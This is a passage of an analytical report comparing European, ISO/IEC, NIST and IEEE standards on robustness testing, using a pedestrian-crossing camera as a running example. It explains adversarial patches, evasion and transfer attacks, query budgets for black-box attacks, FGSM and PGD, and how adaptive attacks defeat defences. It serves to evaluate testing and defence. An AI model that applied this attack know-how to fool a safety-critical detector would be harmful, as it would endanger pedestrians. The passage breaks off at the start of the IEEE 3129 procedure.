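Clause 11.5, "Adversarial testing", has four parts: general requirements, the identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. The last part improves on the Act, whose Article 9 does not mention threat models. A test result means little unless the provider states what it assumed the attacker knew. An attacker who has a copy of the detector can optimise a patch on a home computer, while one who can only watch the traffic lights has to work by trial and error.

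Clause 11.5 starts on page 37, and the next clause, on confidentiality testing, starts on page 38. Adversarial testing of every kind of high-risk AI, from street cameras to software that sorts job applications, therefore takes up two pages at most. That is probably too little space to specify printed patches of fixed sizes, a set of distances and angles, and the lighting for each trial. The clause more likely sets out what a provider's test plan has to contain.

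Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is shorter still. It shares page 39 with the headings for two other kinds of testing and the start of the clause on documentation. The German edition, whose contents list DIN publishes, has a slightly different layout but gives the clause just as little space. The clause probably requires the provider to set and justify its own maximum attack success rate. Even a single sentence could state a number, but one maximum for all high-risk AI would make little sense.

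According to the scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. If those criteria are in clauses 10 and 11, they seem likely to concern the kind and quality of the provider's work more than how many pedestrians its detector may miss.

### Is a patch a small perturbation?

prEN 18282 defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one, which causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The accompanying example is an artificial noise pattern that misleads image recognition. This fits the digital attacks in much of the research, but the patterned jacket fits it badly, because the definition doesn't explain how to measure "small".

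Suppose a digital attack changes every one of the 6.2 million numbers in the crossing camera's picture by 8. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels changes only 30,000 numbers, but let us say it changes each by 100. The overall distance between the original and altered pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

digital attack: 8 × √6,220,800 ≈ 20,000

patch: 100 × √30,000 ≈ 17,300

| Measure of size | Digital attack | Patch |
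|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one number | 8 | 100 |
| Numbers changed | 6.2 million | 30,000 |
| Overall distance | about 20,000 | about 17,300 |

The patch's largest change to any single number is more than twelve times that of the digital attack. But the patch alters only about 1/200 as many numbers, and its overall distance from the original picture is slightly smaller. A person comparing the two pictures would notice the patch at once and probably not the digital attack. The patch's relative size also depends on the area it is measured against. It covers 0.5% of the picture, but 40% of the pedestrian's box if that box measures 100 by 250 pixels.

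Comparing the input with an "expected" one is also difficult in a physical attack. In a digital attack, a tester can subtract the original picture from the altered one, but in a physical attack the camera only records the scene with the jacket in it. A tester can photograph the same person in a plain coat, but the pose and the light will have changed. It is also not obvious that a plain coat is the expected input, since some people normally wear boldly patterned jackets.

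The draft defines model evasion much more broadly, as an attack that lets the attacker alter the system's correct behaviour "on specific input or classes of inputs". The definition does not limit the size of the change to the input, so it covers a large visible patch and, apparently, a lamp aimed at the lens. Other definitions support this broad reading. Input data includes data that the system acquires directly, and a note on the data used in operation mentions sensor data.

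The two terms also differ on intent, because model evasion requires an attacker and an adversarial example, as defined, does not. The shop-bought jacket that happens to confuse the detector could therefore be an adversarial example if its pattern counts as small, while the printed jacket designed to confuse it might not be if its pattern counts as large. That is close to the reverse of what the Act means by "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

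The draft therefore covers large patches, but as model evasion. It is less clear that the tests must include them. The heading of clause 10.3, on measures, names both adversarial attacks and model evasion. The headings under clause 11.5, on tests, mention only adversarial attacks, which a note to the definitions says rely on adversarial examples. On a literal reading, a provider would need measures against large patches but could limit its adversarial tests to small perturbations. The text of clause 11.5 may well rule this out. If it doesn't, a provider could run a digital test at ε = 8, without printing a patch or testing on a street, and argue that it had followed the standard.

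It is also unclear what counts as an "attack", which the draft, following an information security standard, defines as an attempt to harm, steal or misuse an "asset". Someone who walks past a road authority's detector in a patterned jacket touches nothing the authority owns, so the jacket may not meet this definition unless the detector's correct operation counts as an asset. Annex D, which is binding, lists the assets specific to AI, but the sample does not include its contents. A list that included sensors and the data they record would settle the question, while a list of datasets, models and code would leave it open to argument.

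National bodies have a good reason to object, because the European Commission's request forbids the standards to define a term in a way that contradicts the Act's intent, even if the Act doesn't formally define the term. Deleting the word "small" would remove most of the problem. The experts may have made that change after the enquiry closed in July, but under the accelerated procedure the public may not find out until the standard is published.

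### The computer vision draft, prEN 18281

prEN 18281, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers how to score test results. The free sample contains clauses 1 to 5 and part of clause 6, which defines the metrics. For clause 7, on which metrics suit which task, and clause 8, on test data and other resources, it gives only the headings and a short description in the overview.

One of the metrics is detection accuracy. The tester first decides when a predicted box matches a real object, usually by requiring that the area shared by the two boxes be at least half of the total area they cover. Then

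detection accuracy = TP / (TP + FN + FP),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of missed objects and FP the number of false detections. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians use the crossing. A detector that misses 20 of them and reports 30 who aren't there scores 980/1,030, or 95.1%. One that misses 30 and reports 20 false ones scores 970/1,020, which is also 95.1%. The second detector has missed half as many people again, at a crossing where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The draft does warn that the consequences of error should inform the choice and weighting of metrics, so a careful provider would report missed pedestrians separately.

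The draft is strict about how to calculate the scores. Every quantitative metric must be fully reproducible, and the software must guard against errors such as division by zero. Other parts of the draft are visibly unfinished, and one passage still contains the placeholder "X key types of errors".

None of its headings mentions weather, degraded images or attacks. The evaluation uses whatever test data the provider supplies. The overview says these data "should" be statistically representative of real operating conditions, with an appropriate balance of conditions. In a standard, "should" marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement. Clause 8 might be firmer about the size and diversity of the test data.

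Representative data would include some fog but almost no adversarial patches. If 2% of crossings take place in fog, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 200 foggy ones, enough for a rough separate score if the provider chooses to calculate one. Even if one pedestrian in 100,000 wore an adversarial patch, the expected number in the set would be 0.1. A provider therefore has to add patches deliberately, and the overview and headings of prEN 18281 show no requirement to do so.

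The draft describes its metrics as "point-in-time" measurements under defined test conditions, which on their own do not guarantee stable performance elsewhere. They can serve as inputs to a robustness assessment. For example, a provider could score its detector on clear images and again on the same scenes with fog or a patch, then report the difference. The draft refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for how to assess robustness, but that number now seems to belong to the transparency standard, so the reference will not help readers until the committee changes it to Part 5.

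Unlike prEN 18282, prEN 18281 also has no annex in its contents list that connects it to the AI Act's requirements. In this form, it could hardly give a presumption of conformity by itself. Another standard would have to refer to it, and the most natural candidates, Parts 4 and 5 of the trustworthiness framework, have not yet appeared as drafts.

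## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF ask for?

The European standards on robustness are unfinished, but the crossing camera's provider can already work to ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Both deal with robustness and security, but neither sets a pass mark for either. A company can get certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to the NIST framework.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

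Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), contain the main requirements. The provider must first define which of its activities the management system covers. Its top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The provider must then assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and assess the systems' impact on individuals and society. It must also audit itself, hold management reviews and correct every "nonconformity", or failure to fulfil a requirement.

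Under ISO/IEC 42001, the provider sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. An auditor can check that the provider has such criteria and applies them, but the standard sets no limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

Annex A adds a list of controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, gives the titles of the controls on a system's life cycle. For four of them, the crossing camera's provider might show an auditor the following:

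| Control | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | A test plan, the criteria for release and the signed results |
| A.6.2.5 Deployment | A checklist for each crossing, covering the camera's height, angle and lighting |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Monthly detection figures and a procedure for dirty lenses |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | A record of each time the camera failed or lost its picture |

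Verification confirms that the detector meets its specification, for example that it finds 99% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. Validation confirms that the specification is good enough for the intended use, here a street where a missed pedestrian can get hurt. Control A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document measures for both and to specify criteria for using them, but the organisation chooses the measures and criteria.

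ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out a control if it justifies the exclusion. The company must write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and gives its reasons for including or excluding each one. A company that sells pedestrian detectors could hardly justify excluding verification and validation, but it could decide that its tests need not include adversarial attacks.

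Annex B gives guidance on each control, mostly in sentences with "should". The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Implementation of 42001* describe the life-cycle controls as process requirements that "leave many details undefined". The slides also say that standards for more specialised domains are more prescriptive.

### What a certificate proves

Suppose two companies make crossing cameras and test them on the same 1,000 pictures of pedestrians, all taken in clear weather. Company A's procedure allows it to release any detector that finds at least 90% of the pedestrians. Its detector finds 93%, and the company releases it. Company B's procedure sets the minimum at 99.9%. Its detector finds 99.8%, and a manager releases it anyway, without the approval that the procedure requires.

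The auditor would record a nonconformity at company B and might find nothing wrong at company A, even though A's detector missed 70 pedestrians and B's missed only two. Neither company has tested its detector in fog or against an adversarial patch, and both could still hold a certificate once B corrected its release procedure.

A good auditor would probably question company A's 90%. If the company's impact assessment lists injury to pedestrians as a possible harm, the company will struggle to explain why one miss in ten is acceptable. But the auditor would have to argue from the company's documents, because the standard sets no limit.

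The certificate therefore shows that the company has a process for managing its AI and follows it, but not that its AI has any measured level of robustness. A control may not work even if the company follows it faithfully. According to a note in the ISO/IEC text, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

A product test report, by contrast, would identify the version of the detector, the patches or weather used in the trials, and the number of misses. This is much more useful than a certificate to a road authority that wants to know whether the camera can detect someone in a patterned jacket, but the results may no longer hold after the next software update. The authority therefore has good reason to want the certificate as well, because a certified company should at least have a procedure for deciding when an update needs new tests and someone responsible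 for checking lenses for scratches.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists it as published. Better auditors should make the certificate more reliable, but it would still cover only the management system, not the detector.

### Why Europe wrote a separate standard

On 13 March 2026, CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. It is still not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, though the letters EN could easily mislead a buyer into thinking that compliance with it gives a presumption of conformity. Its European foreword does not mention a request from the European Commission, unlike the foreword to the draft of EN 18286, the separate standard on quality management.

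ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk more broadly than the EU AI Act does, which illustrates the mismatch that led the European Commission to ask for a separate standard. In ISO/IEC 42001, risk is the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative. If a cheaper camera brought the company more contracts than expected, that would also count as a risk. The October 2025 draft from CEN-CENELEC follows the Act and counts only harm, which includes injury and interference with fundamental rights.

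ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft also treat outside requirements differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation identifies what regulators, customers and other interested parties require, then determines which of those requirements its management system will address. Its AI policy must still include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so it cannot ignore the law. The European draft is much more direct, obliging the provider to build its compliance strategy around the Act's requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, and to plan for monitoring after sale and for reporting serious incidents.

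A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't have to start again, because an annex to the European draft shows which of its clauses correspond to those in ISO/IEC 42001. But the draft doesn't fill the gap on testing, since a provider may still rely on its own technical solution, as a maker of fall detectors does in one of the draft's examples.

### The four functions of the NIST framework

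NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it can apply to any kind of AI, but it lists outcomes to achieve instead of requirements for an auditor to check. NIST groups these outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage.

Govern covers the whole organisation and every stage of its work. For the camera's provider, it would include deciding who can stop a release. Under map, the provider describes the crossing, the people who use it and the ways the detector could harm them. It also decides how much risk it will tolerate. Measure covers choosing metrics and running the tests. Under manage, the provider decides whether to go ahead and whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the remaining risks.

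"Accept" is a legitimate response in this scheme. A provider could find that an adversarial patch defeats its detector, document the finding and accept the risk. Under the framework, the provider should then tell buyers and users about the remaining risk.

### Robustness and resilience in the framework

The framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, two of which are most relevant to misleading inputs. The first is "valid and reliable". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) places robustness here and defines it, using wording from an ISO/IEC document, as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST also wants a robust system to minimise harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. For example, if a crossing camera loses its picture in fog, the system could meet this requirement by holding the cars at red.

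According to the same passage, accuracy figures should always come with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. Company A's clear-weather pictures would not represent those conditions at any crossing that gets fog or rain.

The second characteristic is "secure and resilient". NIST names adversarial examples among the common security concerns. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in its environment or use. Security includes resilience and also ways to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks.

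Under NIST's framework, mud on the lens is a matter of robustness and resilience, while a sticker placed there to blind the detector also concerns security. The AI Act covers these two cases in separate paragraphs. NIST's overlapping categories are untidy, but an engineer who follows them is less likely to test only for mud.

NIST leaves the figures to the organisation. It recommends "human judgment" in choosing both the metrics and the "precise threshold values".

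### What MEASURE 2 demands

The outcomes closest to a test are in the second category of the measure function, MEASURE 2. The wording of four of them, as NIST reproduces it in a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, matters most for the crossing camera:

- **MEASURE 2.3** covers performance, which the organisation measures and demonstrates "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".
- **MEASURE 2.5** expects a system "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", with documented limits on how far the results generalise.
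- **MEASURE 2.6** expects a system "demonstrated to be safe", whose remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance and which can fail safely.
- **MEASURE 2.7** expects the organisation to have security and resilience "evaluated and documented".

None of the four contains a number. MEASURE 2.3 does not define "similar", and it allows qualitative measures instead of quantitative ones. A provider could test its detector on a quiet car park in daylight and argue that this resembles a crossing. A sceptical buyer would ask about night, rain and crowds. MEASURE 2.5 would help the buyer, because the provider should have documented that its results came from a car park.

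Whether a system meets MEASURE 2.6 depends on the provider's risk tolerance. Suppose the provider tolerates one missed pedestrian in 1,000, and 2,000 people use the crossing each day. The camera may miss two people a day and still be within the tolerance. Most will come to no harm, since a driver may see them or no car may be coming. But the framework does not require the provider to express its tolerance as misses per day, which would make the same risk look much more serious.

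MEASURE 2.6 calls for a demonstration that the system is safe, whereas MEASURE 2.7 calls only for security to be evaluated and the results documented. A provider could test ten jackets with different adversarial patches, find that nine of them defeat its pedestrian detector, and achieve MEASURE 2.7, on the wording alone, by recording the result. MEASURE 2.6 should still prevent the release, because a missed pedestrian is a safety risk whatever the cause, but only if the provider includes attacks in its estimate of the remaining risk.

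The provider may also leave some risks unmeasured. Under MEASURE 1.1, it should document those that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. An entry such as "we have not tested lamps aimed at the lens" would achieve this outcome and be valuable to a road authority, but it would provide no evidence of robustness.

NIST's comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 links MEASURE 2.7 to seven controls, on matters such as data, roles, policies and design documentation, but surprisingly not to the control on verification and validation. A company that relied on this comparison could document its security at length without testing the detector against attacks. In its own comparison, the AI Verify Foundation links its security and robustness checks to a group of controls that includes verification and validation. That seems more sensible for a camera, since the title of the verification and validation control doesn't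 limit it to ordinary conditions.

### NIST's catalogue of attacks

A provider can look up attacks in NIST AI 100-2, a voluntary report that classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), sorts attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The last three are the main parts of a threat model.

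A patterned jacket that misleads a deployed model counts as an evasion attack in this scheme. The report describes adversarial examples as inputs that "often" need only a minimal perturbation, so a large visible patch can also qualify. The definition in the European cybersecurity draft may exclude such a patch.

A short passage on "physically realizable" attacks describes printed glasses frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. It also explains that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat several bounding boxes of different sizes, and the pattern has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. The passage summarizes research and does not specify how large a printed patch should be or how many angles to test.

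An attacker without a copy of the model has to work by trial and error, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries against a classifier. If each try at the crossing took one 90-second traffic-light cycle, 1,000 tries would take 25 hours, and changes in daylight would probably add many more hours. An attacker could avoid most of that work by designing the patch on a similar detector at home and hoping it also works on the camera. Such transfers often succeed, so a provider should be cautious about assuming that secrecy protects its model.

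#### Attacks outside the laboratory

The real cases in the report are cruder than the laboratory ones. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples about which a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites built to steal passwords) was uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and had not optimised their images mathematically.

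These cases come from fraud, where attackers expect to make money, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone would attack a crossing. They are still a good reason to include crude attacks in a test plan, because a provider that tests only carefully optimised patches could overlook an attack as simple as a strip of tape on the lens.

#### The limits of defences

Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks, and others have then broken them with stronger ones. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another circumvented 13 defences by tailoring its attacks to each one. The report recommends testing any new defence with such "adaptive" attacks. For the crossing camera, this means that a provider who trains its detector on 50 patches should have a tester create new patches against the retrained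 detector, because testing with the original 50 would overstate its robustness.

Three kinds of defence have held up better:

- **Adversarial training** adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.
- **Randomised smoothing** evaluates the model's predictions on inputs with added noise. It can also reduce accuracy.
- **Formal verification** uses mathematical methods to check the model's output. It requires heavy computation.

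The loss of accuracy is a problem at a crossing. Suppose training on patches raises the detection rate for people in adversarial jackets from 20% to 80%, but lowers it for everyone else from 99.9% to 99.8%. If one pedestrian in 100,000 wears such a jacket, then among a million pedestrians the system will detect six more of the ten wearers but miss about 1,000 more of the other people. The provider might do better to add a second sensor.

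That calculation would change if the attacks became common, or if someone used a patch to hide other people from the camera. NIST AI 100-2 makes no recommendation on how much risk to tolerate, on the grounds that this depends too much on the application. It does describe testing before deployment as worthwhile, since testing can prevent many attacks and make the rest harder, but it advises organisations in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing as well.

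#### Dioptra

Dioptra is NIST's free software platform for testing AI models, including their response to adversarial attacks. The user supplies a model and data, chooses the attacks and defences, and runs an experiment that others can repeat. It could help the camera's provider compare a detector before and after adversarial training under identical conditions.

Dioptra does not specify which attacks are relevant or what result is good enough. It also works on digital data, so before the provider could use it to test printed jackets, somebody would have to print them and photograph people wearing them at the right distances and in the right light. An experiment that only pasted patches into image files would be a digital test.

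### What NIST changed in 2026

NIST is revising the AI RMF, but version 1.0 is still current. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a concept note, dated 7 April 2026, for a profile that will adapt the framework to critical infrastructure and point operators to specific risk management practices. This profile could be the most relevant addition for a road authority, but it is only planned so far.

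NIST's separate *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is slightly further along and exists as a preliminary draft. It covers both the risks AI systems create and the use of AI for defence, and organises them by the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor to AI 100-2, with comments due by 18 December. According to the announcement by NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. A company that makes street cameras will probably gain less from this focus than one that runs software agents. (The draft says "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions said "AI". The AI RMF has kept its name.)

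NIST's new evaluation platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, is the nearest thing to a common test. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. A test is harder to game when developers have not seen the data. A hidden set of foggy crossings and photographed adversarial patches would suit this format well. The test would still need an acceptance criterion to determine which grades count as a pass.

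### The case for leaving out the numbers

ISO/IEC 42001 has to work for a bank that scores loan applications as well as for a company that makes street cameras. It therefore requires organisations to define release criteria and keep to them, rather than setting a maximum rate of missed pedestrians, which would mean nothing to the bank. This requirement can also apply to systems that nobody has built yet. Organisations are meant to combine the standard with more specialised standards and their own experience.

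NIST can also argue that fixed tests against attackers become outdated. If a standard contained 50 patches, developers would train their detectors on those 50 and attackers would design a different one. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to support continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Under that model, a system that passed a test before sale would still need monitoring and updates.

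The argument is much weaker for natural perturbations. Fog does not change in response to a published test, so a fixed fog test could stay useful for years. And while a general document has good reason to leave out the number for a pedestrian detector, the detector's provider still needs one from somewhere. At present it can choose its own under all of these documents:

| Document or tool | Who uses it | What evidence it demands | Whether it sets a test |
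|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide or use AI, and their auditors | Records showing that the management system exists and that the organisation follows it | No. The organisation chooses its tests and criteria |
| NIST AI RMF | Any organisation, voluntarily | Documented results, including performance in deployment-like conditions and risk within the organisation's own tolerance | No. It describes outcomes without methods or thresholds |
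| NIST AI 100-2 | People who design, evaluate or govern AI systems | None | No. It classifies attacks and recommends adaptive ones for testing defences |
| Dioptra | People who test AI models | None, but it records the experiments they run | No. It runs the tests that the user selects |

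## Which published standards contain a robustness test?

The provider of the crossing camera could take its test from a published standard. Two candidates deal specifically with robustness: the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on neural networks, and IEEE 3129, on image recognition services. Nearly all modern image detectors are neural networks, which compute their scores through many layers of weighted sums. IEEE 3129 comes closest to a ready-made test, with a procedure, a list of attacks and formulas for the results, but the tester applies them to image files. None of these documents sets a pass level.

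| Document | State | Attacks | Physical conditions | Sample size | Pass level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Published 2021 | None prescribed | Field trials as one option | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Every change in a set the user defines | Only as mathematical descriptions | None | None |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft | Two digital methods as examples | Light and weather as examples | None | The user sets it before the test |
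| IEEE 3129 | Published 2023 | 28 examples, all digital | Simulated by software | At least 10,000 images recommended | None |

### ISO/IEC 24029-1: three kinds of evidence

Part 1 is a technical report, so it gives background but no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances" (ISO, 2021). No camera could meet that definition, so a tester has to state a narrower goal. The report warns that "robust to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained" is still too vague, because a network could meet that goal for some inputs and fail it completely for others. The crossing camera's provider would need a goal closer to "finds adults in light fog at up to 20 metres".

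The report sorts the methods into three groups:

- **Statistical methods** measure performance on a reference set of data and again on data from changed conditions. If the drop is small enough, the system counts as robust.
- **Formal methods** prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined domain.
- **Empirical methods** rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. They include field trials, in which people try the system in the actual situations it is intended for.

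A field trial is the most direct of these methods for testing the camera against real fog or a real patterned jacket. Its results are harder to reproduce, partly because they can depend on an observer's opinion. ISO advises testers to combine methods.

Part 1 also describes a workflow in which the tester states goals and metrics, plans and runs the tests, analyses and interprets the results, and then decides whether the system is robust. If it isn't, the tester returns to an earlier step and may add goals or modify the metrics. Modifying a metric makes sense when it was badly chosen, but a provider whose detector failed in fog could also switch to a more lenient one and try again. The workflow allows other stakeholders to approve the criteria at the start, and a road authority would be wise to insist on this.

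### ISO/IEC 24029-2: proving local robustness

Part 2 concerns proofs. Let f(x) be the label that a network gives to picture x. The network is locally robust at x, for a limit ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

A proof differs from a test because it covers every permitted picture, including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. With ε = 8, each of the 6.2 million numbers in the crossing camera's picture can take up to 17 values, so the number of permitted pictures can be as high as 17 multiplied by itself about 6.2 million times. Testing a billion of them would cover only a tiny fraction.

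A "local" guarantee holds only for inputs close to one picture. ISO (2023) acknowledges that it does not extend to other pictures in the test set or to new pedestrians the system encounters. A global property would hold for all possible inputs. Engineers can write one for an aircraft's collision avoidance system, whose inputs are meaningful quantities such as distance and speed. Writing one for a camera system is much harder because nobody has a formula for which grids of pixel values show a pedestrian.

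The definition also requires only that the label stay the same, even if it is wrong. If the detector is locally robust at x but misses the pedestrian there, it will miss her in every similar picture too. ISO avoids this problem in its own example by starting from a correctly classified image of a car and checking that the label stays the same for every rotation of up to 5 degrees.

Part 2 requires anyone who claims stability to define at least the inputs and outputs covered and the property they expect to hold. The standard does not specify how large ε should be.

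#### How a verifier finds a proof

A verifier is a program that takes the network and the permitted changes and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. One common method tracks ranges of values through the network. If a pixel value is 100 and ε is 8, the verifier starts with the range 92 to 108. It then calculates the lowest and highest values each weighted sum can take, layer by layer, up to the final score. If the lowest possible pedestrian score is still above the detector's threshold, the verifier has proved that no permitted change can push the score below it.

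The computed ranges are too wide. Suppose two units in the network always output the same value h, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score is 0.1 + h − h, which is always 0.1. A verifier that treats the two units separately has to allow for 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it cannot prove that the score stays positive. Errors like this accumulate over the layers of a large network until the result is inconclusive.

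An exact method avoids the error by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks replace every negative sum with zero, so each unit is either "on" or "off". Each case fixes which units are on and which are off, and within it the whole network is a linear formula. If the permitted changes leave n units uncertain, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Fifty uncertain units give up to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ cases, which would take 36 years to check at a million per second. Good verifiers use the ranges to rule out most cases early, but large networks have far more than 50 uncertain units.

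Verifiers have handled some very large networks. In 2022, the benchmarks for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The tasks covered changes ranging from a single altered pixel to a very slight alteration of the whole picture. Size alone is a poor guide to whether a network can be verified, since a verifier may succeed on a large network when the allowed changes are tiny and fail on a small one when they are larger. The network's design also matters. ISO identifies self-attention, the central component of transformer networks, as the hardest part of a transformer to verify, and many recent detectors use it.

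Randomised smoothing, the defence based on added noise, works with still larger models, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The certificate covers changes with an overall distance of up to 0.5, where each pixel's red, green and blue values run from 0 to 1. It doesn't cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which is a distance of √3, or about 1.7.

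#### Small changes everywhere, or a large change in one place

A "picture" of only three numbers is enough to show the problem. Suppose the inputs are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is

s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1.4 = 0.6.

A positive score means "pedestrian". If each input changes by at most ε, the score can fall by at most (2 + 1 + 3) × ε = 6ε. The score therefore stays positive as long as every input changes by less than 0.6/6 = 0.1, which proves local robustness.

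Suppose an attacker controls only the third input, as if a patch covered it. Lowering that input from 0.7 to 0 changes the score by 3 × (−0.7) = −2.1. The new score is −1.5, so the system no longer detects the pedestrian. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only small changes across all the inputs, so it doesn't apply to a large change in one of them.

Since Part 2 leaves the domain to the user, the provider could instead use the verifier to check robustness to patches. In the example, setting the first input to its worst value leaves a score of 0.2, and setting the second to its worst value leaves 0.1. Only changing the third input can flip the decision, and the verifier would return that change as a counterexample.

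At the crossing, a patch of 100 by 100 pixels gives the attacker 30,000 numbers that can take any value, so the ranges become very wide. The patch could also sit in about 1.8 million positions. If a proof succeeded, it would be valuable because it would hold for every ink, fold and lighting colour inside the square, but it would not cover the same jacket at half the distance, where the pattern fills 200 by 200 pixels.

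Part 2 has a possible route into European law because JTC 21, the European drafting committee, helped to prepare it. However, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the CEN/CENELEC project to adopt it unchanged as a European standard, is recorded only at a preliminary stage, dated 10 January 2023.

### ISO/IEC 24029-3: measuring the drop

Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the part most providers would probably use, but it is still a draft. The vote on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's record of the ISO project, and ISO still listed Part 3 as under development in June.

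The draft is stricter than Part 1. ISO (2025) requires users to set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. They must test each kind of perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations, so a provider would test fog and darkness separately, then together. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect new data and check them against the same thresholds, which could reveal the effect of a scratched lens.

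The draft leaves the thresholds to the user, who bases them on the task, the context and good practice, and may postpone the decision until the design stage, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A provider that waits would already know how well its detector performs when it sets the thresholds. This is sometimes the only way to learn what is achievable, but the resulting figure may reflect the detector's abilities more than the danger at the crossing.

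The simplest method compares performance in expected and unexpected conditions. Suppose the detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 97% in fog, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. If the provider has set a threshold of 3 points, the draft requires the system to "be considered robust" in this respect, even though it misses 30 of every 1,000 pedestrians in fog, compared with 5 in clear weather. A detector that finds only 70% in both conditions would also pass, so the threshold is useful only alongside a separate accuracy requirement.

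Another method counts individual failures. A provider could take 1,000 pictures in which the detector finds the pedestrian, add fog to each one and count how many pedestrians the detector then misses. This count is easier to interpret for a crossing, because each failure is a missed person.

#### Random changes and chosen ones

The draft also lets the user estimate the probability that a change to the input will break a robustness property, and compare that estimate with a critical level. This method suits sensor noise, which is random, but it can badly underestimate the risk from an attacker.

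Suppose a score is a sum of 6.2 million numbers, all with the same weight w. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by 6.2 million × εw. Random noise of the same size moves some numbers up and others down, so most of it cancels out. Its typical effect is √6,200,000 × εw, or about 2,500 × εw. The attacker therefore moves the score about 2,500 times as far as typical noise does, so a detector could pass a million random trials and still fail the first deliberate attack.

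The draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness allows the user to calculate the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", using methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) or Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). FGSM changes every pixel value once, by the maximum amount ε, in the direction that increases the model's error. PGD takes several smaller steps and moves the image back within the limit if a step exceeds it, which usually makes it the stronger attack.

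The clause does not specify a maximum perturbation or a number of steps. A provider could therefore choose a tiny ε, run only FGSM and report an excellent result. Such a result would be a weak basis for trust, because stronger attacks have often broken defences that survived weaker ones.

Elsewhere the draft describes adversarial examples as inputs with "slight perturbations", so it has the same difficulty with large patches as the European cybersecurity draft. But its rules on data would permit a physical test, because they let testers create pairs of inputs by hand that differ only in the feature under test. For example, a provider could photograph the same person at the same spot in a plain jacket and then in a patterned one. The draft does not require this or specify how many people and jackets would be enough.

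### IEEE 3129: a procedure with blanks to fill in

The engineering association IEEE (2023) published IEEE 3129 on 2 June 2023 and lists it as an active standard. It covers services that receive an image over a programming interface, usually in the cloud, and return labels or bounding boxes. The tester needs only the output, not access to the model. The crossing camera's detector may well run on the pole rather than in the cloud, but a tester could feed it image files in the same way.

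The test runs as follows:

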